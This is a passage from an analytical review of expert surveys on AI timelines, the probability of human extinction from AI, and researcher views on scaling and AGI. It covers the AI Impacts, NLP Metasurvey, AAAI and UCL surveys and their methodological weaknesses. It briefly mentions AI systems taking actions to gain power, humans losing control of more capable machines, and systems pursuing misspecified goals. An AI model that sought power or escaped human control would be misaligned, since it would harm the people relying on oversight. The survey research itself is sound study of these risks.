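The mean gives a date as late as 2843 because opinion is split. Respondents' probabilities of full automation by 2100 fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The mean can't reach 80% until most of the probabilities in the first cluster have risen, which takes centuries. With the median, the 80% date for the pooled answers is earlier than the one originally calculated for HLMI alone, even though half of the pooled answers concern full automation, which respondents expected much later than HLMI.

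Neither method is simply correct, and Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that using the median was an improvement. He was moderately confident about pooling the questions, because readers otherwise pick the date that suits them. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the preprint, six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave the dates for both HLMI and full automation, and 13 gave neither.

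The post *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* presented the reanalysis as a sign that experts expect advanced AI later than people had heard. The reanalysis used the same answers that had produced 2047, so the later date did not reflect a change in anyone's views. It depends heavily on giving the question about occupations equal weight. Pooling carries an error into the result if many respondents misread that question as being about adoption, but it corrects an error if the people answering about HLMI had pictured something less than every task. Quoting 2047 alone is incomplete, because the same survey gave 2116 for nearly the same event.

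The published charts had a narrow band around the average curve, showing how precisely the team had measured the average. Adamczewski's simplest change, and perhaps his most useful, was to replace this band with the range covered by the middle half of respondents, which shows how much they disagreed. This range is 1% to 60% for the chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048.

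### How fast things would move afterwards

The ESPAI team asked some respondents to suppose that HLMI already existed and to say what would follow, because a predicted arrival date doesn't show whether researchers expect HLMI to transform the world quickly.

One question was about the argument for an *intelligence explosion*. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median respondent in 2023 thought there was "about an even chance" (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct. Tenfold faster progress would probably be transformative in the sense of rivalling the industrial revolution, so the answers are some of the survey's most direct evidence on whether researchers expect a transformation.

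The team also asked how likely two developments were within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. Most respondents therefore did not expect a sudden leap, but thought a very large change was likely within thirty years. About 300 people answered each of these questions, far fewer than gave dates for HLMI.

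These answers have barely changed since 2016. The only median to move was the chance of vastly superior AI within thirty years, which rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and then stayed there. The release of ChatGPT and its rivals may have led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but it did not noticeably change what they thought would happen after it arrived.

The 60% is close to the 50% that the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a decade earlier, although their thirty years began with a much less capable machine. ESPAI's thirty years begin with one that already beats human workers at everything, so less further progress should be needed. Its respondents still saw a 40% chance of falling short, which may be another sign that they pictured something less capable than the definition requires.

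## The AI Impacts surveys: the chance of human extinction

ESPAI also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023 the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Critics have objected to the questions, the sample, the funding and the idea of assigning a probability to such an event.

### Four versions of the question

Everyone who took the 2023 survey was asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possibilities for its overall long-run effect on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

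Near the end of the survey, each respondent also gave a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A randomly chosen half estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause it. A quarter estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the remaining quarter estimated the chance that AI advances would cause it within 100 years. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

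| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

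Before rounding, the shares in the last column run from 37.8% to 51.4%. One sentence in the published paper describes them as the shares who answered "greater than" 10%, but that can't be right for the version about control, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would be above 10%, which it isn't.

All four versions of the question cover other outcomes besides extinction. The team wanted to include futures in which people survive but humanity's future is effectively lost, and AI Impacts lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstates what respondents said.

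A minority of respondents gave very high answers, which raises the means well above the medians. On the question about overall effects, one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

Some of the answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI causing the disaster in any way. Yet the question about losing control had the higher median and mean. The same thing happened in 2022, when 162 people answered the question about control and 149 answered the general one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that this could be due to chance or to the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find an event more likely when its description fits a familiar story. Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 result, because the groups were much larger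 and the 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error.

The question about overall effects assumes that HLMI arrives, which should make disaster more likely, but its mean is only 9%. This is probably because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for each, and could assign milder harms to "on balance bad". Adding a limit of 100 years to the general version lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Either respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

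### Good outcomes, and changes since 2016

The same researchers also gave high probabilities to good outcomes.

| Mean probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
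| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | not asked | 20.5% | 19.4% |

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so most can't be described simply as optimists or pessimists.

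The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The mean rose and then fell back, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% dropped from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. This drop may not reflect a decline in worry, because answers to the two direct questions asked in both years hardly changed. The 2022 figure is also less reliable, because only 559 of that year's 738 respondents answered the question. If all the others had given less than 10%, the share would have been 36%.

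The median chance of an extremely good outcome changed more clearly, falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and staying there in 2023.

### Whether the questions have a doomsday slant

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them had an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

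The assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Of the four versions, only the question about overall effects included it, and that question had the lowest mean. It also offered as many good outcomes as bad ones.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it, complaining of "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". One version of the question does name a mechanism, the loss of control, and it drew the highest answers, so vagueness alone can't have produced the worry. But van Erven is right that we can't tell from the numbers what respondents were imagining. The survey also listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. That makes it harder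 to work out what respondents had in mind because, as Grace and colleagues point out, this trait is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger.

AI Impacts replied to its critics in October 2025 in the FAQ on its methods, saying that half of the respondents rated concerns such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, though those concerns also included a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. Because the team chose this half at random and the anonymised answers are public, critics could compare the two halves to see whether the order of the questions affected the answers.

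Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else. That is reasonable, but the answers to a direct question only show how likely people think an outcome is once someone else has raised it. When the University College London team let researchers name their own main worry, few mentioned extinction.

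### Whether worried people answered more often

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. She suspected that people who reply have less email or a strong wish to be heard, and so tend to be junior. She also noted that the survey team had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

She was right that senior researchers were less likely to respond. Those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to do so. But their opinions were much like everyone else's, with 59% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

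A more serious possibility is that people who campaign about AI risk were overrepresented in the sample. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more eager to take part, and a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. It argues that they are too few to matter, since only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

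Its best evidence comes from the people at the other end of that scale, who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People with so little interest are unlikely to have joined in order to spread alarm, so campaigners can't be the reason the median is as high as 5%. By contrast, the self-selected audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a median in the range of 40–60%.

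This check supports the median but not the other figures. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, and if such people were overrepresented, they would raise the mean and the share giving 10% or more. Grace and colleagues warn that the difference is hard to interpret, because thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it.

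The check also doesn't show how sceptics who didn't take part would have answered. Dietterich was one of them. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey (492 people) answered no questions. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up on the third, so many may have left for other reasons. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said one reason was that they disliked the effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems.

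Even a modest difference between the people who replied and those who didn't could move the median. On the question about overall effects, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only about 15% of the researchers the team could reach took part in the survey. If fewer than 49% of the rest would have given such an answer, the median for the whole list would be below 5%. A gap of nine points is quite possible, and comparing people by age, citations or employer would not reveal it if it came from their opinions. Saying that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk therefore means assuming that those who didn't reply think much as the respondents do.

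About 1,000 researchers who had recently published at leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. This weaker claim requires no assumption about what their colleagues think.

### Gender, region and workplace

The team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups were clearly under-represented, but the effects on the results are small and differ in direction.

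| Group | Participation in 2023 | How its answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely as average to respond | Those with a first degree from Asia had a median of 10% for extinction or similar, compared with 5% for North America and Europe |
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Had a median of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as in academia |

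More answers from women would probably have lowered the estimates at both extremes, but only slightly, because women made up about one in ten of the researchers in either group. More answers from Asia would have raised the estimate of extinction or similar outcomes, so this imbalance counts against the critics' suspicion that the survey exaggerates the risk.

Respondents who had studied in Asia were also more hopeful, giving an extremely good outcome a median chance of 15%, compared with 10% for those who had studied in North America. Both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median chance of 5% on the same question, so they differed in worry only on the direct questions. People in industry were slightly more hopeful than academics, with a median of 30% for "on balance good" compared with 25%.

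Each of these comparisons covers one characteristic, and the regional ones group people by where they took their first degree. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and works in California counts as Asian in the answers about extinction, which makes it hard to separate the influence of upbringing, training and present surroundings.

### Whether too few people answered

The objection that the extinction figures come from a handful of people was partly true in 2022, when the much-quoted median of 10% came from 162 respondents. They were a random subset, so the small number made the result imprecise but didn't bias it. In the same year, 559 people answered the question about overall effects.

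The objection does not hold for the 2023 survey, in which 2,637 people (95% of respondents) answered one of the three direct questions about extinction and 97% answered the question about overall effects.

Another suspicion is that sceptics quit when they reached the questions about extinction. About 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey. AI Impacts worked out the worst case, in which the 5% who quit and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the direct question were all less worried than those who answered it. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

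This defence does not apply to the 2022 survey, which only 73% of participants finished. If everyone who left before the question about overall effects would have given a very low answer, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. A quarter of the recorded answers were zero, so the 2022 median could have been well below 5%, although there is no evidence that the people who left were unusually sceptical.

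### Whether the organisers and funders have a stake

Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. According to the published paper, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's campaigns, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk, which they thought came at the expense of other issues.

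AI Impacts answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents. The team also argues that it would hardly spend around $100,000 on reducing bias just to gain a motive for introducing it. Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

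The money may be easy to find because the funders care about this particular risk, which weakens the argument about easy money. But the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance, and outsiders can check the published answers, so a false calculation would be easy to catch. The organisers' interests are more likely to have affected their choice of questions, even if they made that choice honestly.

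The organisers' names could also have attracted sympathetic respondents. In 2022 the team varied the combination of logos on its invitations, using those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI, among others. Before reminders, every combination drew responses from 8–9% of recipients. AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment, because the team was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Similar response rates also don't show whether the same kinds of people replied.

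### Whether anyone has grounds for such a number

Dietterich doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their answers. He would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail.

AI Impacts largely agrees about the reliability of the numbers, which it calls rough estimates. It would often rather people studied the risks more seriously than acted on the exact figures. It gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or restrict a technology depends on beliefs about its benefits and harms. The guesses of many well-informed people may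 be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

The disagreement is therefore more about how people use the results than about the results themselves. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers don't rule out a catastrophe, but weak evidence of how likely one is, because respondents have no record of predicting what AI systems will do to a civilisation, even though they know how the systems work. In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

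### What "5 percent" means

Few people have practice in estimating the chance of very rare events, so a respondent might write 5% to mean only that something is unlikely but worth taking seriously. The experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, suggests that this is a real problem, though its subjects were college graduates and not AI researchers.

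Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, gives the figures. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. (Bouchard describes the question as one about human extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues describe it as one about existential risk from AI.)

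The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples. One example was the chance of being killed by lightning, about 1 in 300,000. Such examples may have helped people express a belief they already held, or suggested to them that a sensible answer should be tiny. Asking for a percentage can instead push answers too high by leading people to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. Connacher Murphy, who works at the institute, replied to Bouchard that the result reflects the particular difficulty of measuring beliefs about very low probabilities and should not be confused with the effects of wording in general.

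AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that the effect seriously distorts its own results, for several reasons:

- Someone who believed the chance to be one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents answered 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant something minute.
- If thinking about rare events drastically lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest answers, but theirs are similar or higher.
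- Only one study is known to have found so large an effect, and the lower answers may be no more accurate than the higher ones.

The argument about whole numbers counts against a simple rounding error, but the graduates in the experiment probably had no fixed belief to round, and formed one while reading the question. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of exactly 5%, like the researchers, while similar people gave a tiny number when the format changed. The argument about people who have thought most about the subject is also weak, because worry may have led them to think about it.

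In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while nearly half gave it 10% or more. They all answered the same question in the same format, so although the format may have shifted everyone's answers, it can't account for so large a difference between respondents. The answers are therefore more useful for showing that researchers disagree, and roughly how the more worried compare with the less worried, than for estimating the level of risk that a typical researcher believes in. Asking a random part of a future ESPAI sample to answer in the "1 in X" format would show how much that estimate depends on the format.

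Some of the survey's other questions avoid the difficulty because they don't ask for probabilities. In 2023 the team showed 1,322 respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue the goal people gave it in ways that damage things they forgot to mention, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, 32% called it moderately important and 5% said it was not a real problem. They had read only the case for taking it seriously, which may have encouraged them to agree. About as many thought the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI (31%) as thought it less valuable (30%).

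## Two research communities poll their own members

Some objections to the AI Impacts surveys concern who wrote the questions. In two other surveys, researchers asked their own colleagues about many issues, including the future of AI. A team in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. Large majorities in both surveys doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough, but 73% of the NLP researchers thought AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

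### The NLP survey

The NLP survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of active researchers, defined as people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey. The published results exclude another 153 people who completed it but did not qualify.

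AI Impacts writes to researchers on a list, but the NLP team mostly advertised its survey through Twitter, mailing lists, and flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, promising $10 to charity for each response. Nobody knows how many people saw the survey and ignored it. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. In the version published a year later, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) explain that they did not reweight the answers because the few Asian researchers who replied may not be typical of their colleagues, and giving them extra weight could have added new errors.

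Respondents answered each statement with "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The team offered no neutral option and told people to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly. Respondents could also say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough, and the percentages below exclude those answers. The team left AGI undefined because any definition would have put some people off. Instead, it asked respondents to use the meaning they thought the field should adopt.

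| Statement | Agreed or weakly agreed | Average guess of how many would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Labour automation due to AI "could plausibly lead", in this century, to economic and social changes "on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution" | 73% | 57% |
| It is plausible that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause", in this century, a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | 36% | 37% |
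| Recent developments in large-scale machine learning, such as language modelling, "are significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding how AGI might develop, and its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 58% | 56% |

Because "plausible" is a low bar, someone who puts the chance of a nuclear-scale catastrophe at 2% could agree with the second statement, and so could someone who puts it at 40%. The 36% therefore can't be converted into a probability or compared directly with the medians from AI Impacts. The statement includes disasters that humanity would survive, but it covers only disasters that follow from an AI system's decisions, which seems to leave out a pandemic that people cause with AI's help.

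Newspapers reported this result (*Survey articles* lists the coverage), but many respondents had criticised the statement. Some said they would have agreed if it had mentioned something less extreme than all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Other respondents objected that AI systems don't really make decisions, because people choose their training data, design and use. Those who disagreed for that reason may still have feared a disaster.

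The wording could also have increased agreement. Every respondent saw the same strongly worded claim, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Michael and colleagues considered showing some respondents the opposite claim but decided the results would be too hard to analyse. They suggest reading the answers as a mixture of belief and signalling, since a respondent may agree with a statement partly to side with a familiar camp.

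Some people who thought a catastrophe plausible were still optimistic about their field. Among respondents who expected NLP research to do more good than harm in the future, 32% agreed with the statement about nuclear-level catastrophe, compared with 60% of those who did not expect this. The AI Impacts surveys found a similar mix of hope and worry.

### Guesses about colleagues

The survey is called a metasurvey because it also asked respondents to guess what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each statement. They chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team calculated the average guess by treating each answer as the midpoint of its band, so 40–60% counted as 50%.

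The idea came from the PhilPapers Surveys of professional philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom may rest on what people think other people think. A researcher who misjudges colleagues' views may avoid a worthwhile topic for fear that reviewers will dismiss it, or spend pages defending a view that most readers already hold. In the NLP survey, respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on questions about how to do research.

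| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field should make more use of insights from sciences such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| NLP research will have a good overall effect on the world in future | 87% | 71% |
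| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

Respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed bigger models and more data would be enough, but only about one in six did. This 30-point gap was the widest in the survey. Michael and colleagues took it as a sign that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect the research community's views.

The averages can misrepresent how well informed the field was, because people with no idea tend to choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. The average guess of 47% on scaling could therefore reflect many people being unsure or many being confidently wrong. For the same reason, the accurate guess of 57% on progress towards AGI is weak evidence that researchers knew one another's views. The guess of 37% on nuclear-level catastrophe is somewhat better evidence, because it is further from the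 middle.

An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. On regulation, the average guess was only six points too low, but 31% of those guessing chose the lowest band. Across all the statements, respondents who felt "completely confident" in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 points. Those who felt "slightly confident" were the most accurate, but were still off by an average of 18.5 points.

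Some of the apparent misjudgement may come from the sample. Respondents guessed the views of all active NLP researchers, but the team could compare those guesses only with the answers of the 5% who took part. Most of these were academics, and people in industry may be keener on scaling. The sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. For the guess of 47% to be right about the entire field, about 49% of the researchers who did not take part would have to believe that scaling is enough, nearly three times the share among participants.

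On the larger questions about AI, respondents' clearest mistake was to underestimate how many colleagues took a transformation seriously. Researchers who thought AI could plausibly rival the Industrial Revolution outnumbered those who disagreed by nearly three to one, but the average guess was that the two groups were close in size. Respondents made no similar mistake about catastrophe, so the survey gives no sign that worried researchers were much more common than their colleagues supposed.

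### The AAAI survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then president of AAAI, invited 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of AI research. They worked on its 17 chapters between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The panel included Stuart Russell; Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey; and Oren Etzioni, who had polled AAAI's Fellows in 2016. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Rossi's account of the survey gives no response rate.

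The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* cites it as a sign that many researchers doubt that the dominant approach, in which a model learns to predict the next word, will lead to AGI. But "current AI approaches" covers more than next-word prediction, and respondents may have differed over whether it included newer methods such as reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error that companies were already using by early 2025 to make language models better at reasoning.

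The survey also asked about priorities, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Respondents could choose the first option because they fear AGI or because they think it is a distraction from useful products. The choice also does not imply support for a ban, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most respondents did not support halting the pursuit of AGI.

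| Other AAAI results on safety and reliability | Share |
|---|---|
| Said AI ethics and safety were relevant or very relevant to their own research | 67.5% |
| Named misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges | 75% |
| Named privacy | 59% |
| Named responsibility, such as who is accountable for an AI system | 49% |
| Favoured education as a way to tackle AI safety | 74% |
| Favoured technical research | 72% |
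| Favoured regulation | 61% |
| Said researchers on short-term ethics and on long-term risks should coordinate more | 56% |
| Disagreed that the factual accuracy or trustworthiness of AI would soon be a solved problem | About 60% |

Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on, so these percentages don't describe all 475 people. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI in robots and other physical bodies. The report's chapter on ethics and safety doesn't give its number of respondents, but its percentages fit a total of 160. The exact figure for responsibility, for example, is 49.38%, which matches 79 out of 160 but no whole number of people out of 475.

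Press reports usually apply the 76% to all 475 respondents, but it too may come from a smaller group. If only 160 people answered, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, and there would still be a clear majority. The larger uncertainty is whether people who choose to answer questions about AGI think like those who skip them. The 75% for misinformation has the same problem, since people interested in ethics were probably more likely to choose that subject.

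### Doubting the method

Sarma and colleagues call the dispute about scaling arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into two questions: whether models will keep improving as companies add computing power and data, and, if so, whether the resulting abilities will amount to general intelligence. A respondent could answer "unlikely" because they expect progress to stall, because they expect ever more useful systems that still lack something essential, or because they think one or two new ideas are missing but someone will find them soon.

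Many of the doubters seem to have had other methods in mind. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that a program manipulates explicit facts and rules, as in a logical proof. People who name the techniques they think are missing may well expect human-level AI to be built. The chapter on physical bodies argues that real intelligence depends on interacting with the world, which would make today's language models a poor route to it, but it reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to building machines that perform at or above human level.

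Researchers can doubt the focus on scaling and still fear advanced AI, as Russell does. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that he told New Scientist the vast investment in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the systems, had "always seemed to me to be misplaced". He also co-chaired the AAAI chapter on ethics and safety, which sets out the case that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves.

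The NLP survey found the same combination of views in a larger group. Only 17% thought scaling would solve practically any important problem in the field, while 73% thought AI could plausibly bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If the same people took a side on both statements, at least 56% thought such changes were plausible but did not think scaling was enough. A majority also called large-scale models a significant step towards AGI, which is compatible with doubting that scaling alone could achieve it.

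Twenty-three percent of the NLP respondents agreed that revolutionary change was plausible but disagreed that AGI should be a priority for their field, perhaps because such change could happen without AGI.

The 76% figure still matters for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Anyone who thinks AGI requires an undiscovered method has reason to expect it later, or at least to be less sure of an early date. The 76% probably also includes people who think AGI will never arrive. The survey had no further question about new methods, so its results can't be used to distinguish these people from those who expect a breakthrough within ten years.

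### What has changed since

The NLP respondents were judging large language models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. By July 2023, when the results appeared at a conference, Michael and colleagues were warning that views might have changed. OpenAI had since released GPT-4, which some researchers described as a step towards AGI. AAAI's respondents had seen much better systems, though these still made frequent mistakes. AAAI notes that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half of the short factual questions on a difficult test.

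By late 2026 AI agents could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Respondents in both surveys were judging far weaker systems, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say now. The progress doesn't by itself prove the 76% wrong. They said that scaling alone would not be enough, and they can argue that the progress came from changes in how companies train and use their models as well as from larger models.

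Neither poll appears to have been repeated. AAAI followed its report with video discussions among the people who wrote it, and AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents the first, on AGI. These discussions give the views of a few panel members and include no new survey of the community.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a successor to the NLP survey, though it asked different questions. It collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, although respondents were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology. More than half said that current systems lacked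 the ability to reason, generalise and adapt to new situations, the three abilities that respondents most often considered part of intelligence.

In the 2022 survey, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The later question was about existing systems and used a more demanding word, so the drop from 51% to 29% is not evidence of growing scepticism.

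Even an exact repeat of the 2022 survey would now reach a different community. In a keynote at the ACL's annual meeting in July 2026, the computational linguist Philip Resnik said that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe", arguing that the commercial success of language models had thrown the research community out of balance (Language Log, *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, 2026). If the people publishing at the field's conferences have changed as well, the survey percentages could shift even if no individual had changed their mind. Asking the original respondents again would show how many of them had changed their minds.

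## Surveys that ask what worries researchers most

The surveys of natural language researchers and of AAAI's community mostly gave people statements or options to choose from. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked several thousand AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. About 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' survey the year before, at least half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5% or more. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

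### The UCL survey and its respondents

O'Donovan and colleagues found researchers to survey through papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four sections of the online archive arXiv: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They picked 99,516 authors at random, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and closed the survey after about a month. They offered no payment, and the questionnaire was only in English. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 71% had doctorates. The largest groups by country worked in the United States (25%), the UK (11%) and China (8%). The team's first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and the paper followed in March 2026.

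Most respondents were positive about AI overall. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. So 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, but 42% thought the risks at least as large as the benefits. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 57% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks and 28% saw more risks.

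Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The question gave no date, so someone who expects AGI in 2150 could agree. "Inevitable" is also stronger than "likely", so the 24% may include researchers who expect AGI but believe governments could prevent it. Those who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, 29% wanted this and about 40% did not.

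### How the team sorted 3,718 replies

Before sorting the replies by hand, the team tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help. One researcher then read a tenth of the replies and drew up 65 categories under 35 broader headings. After discussion, the team revised these to 51 categories and gave each reply up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this work over a summer and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper reports no test of whether a second person would have sorted the replies the same way.

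| Category (selected) | What it covers | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
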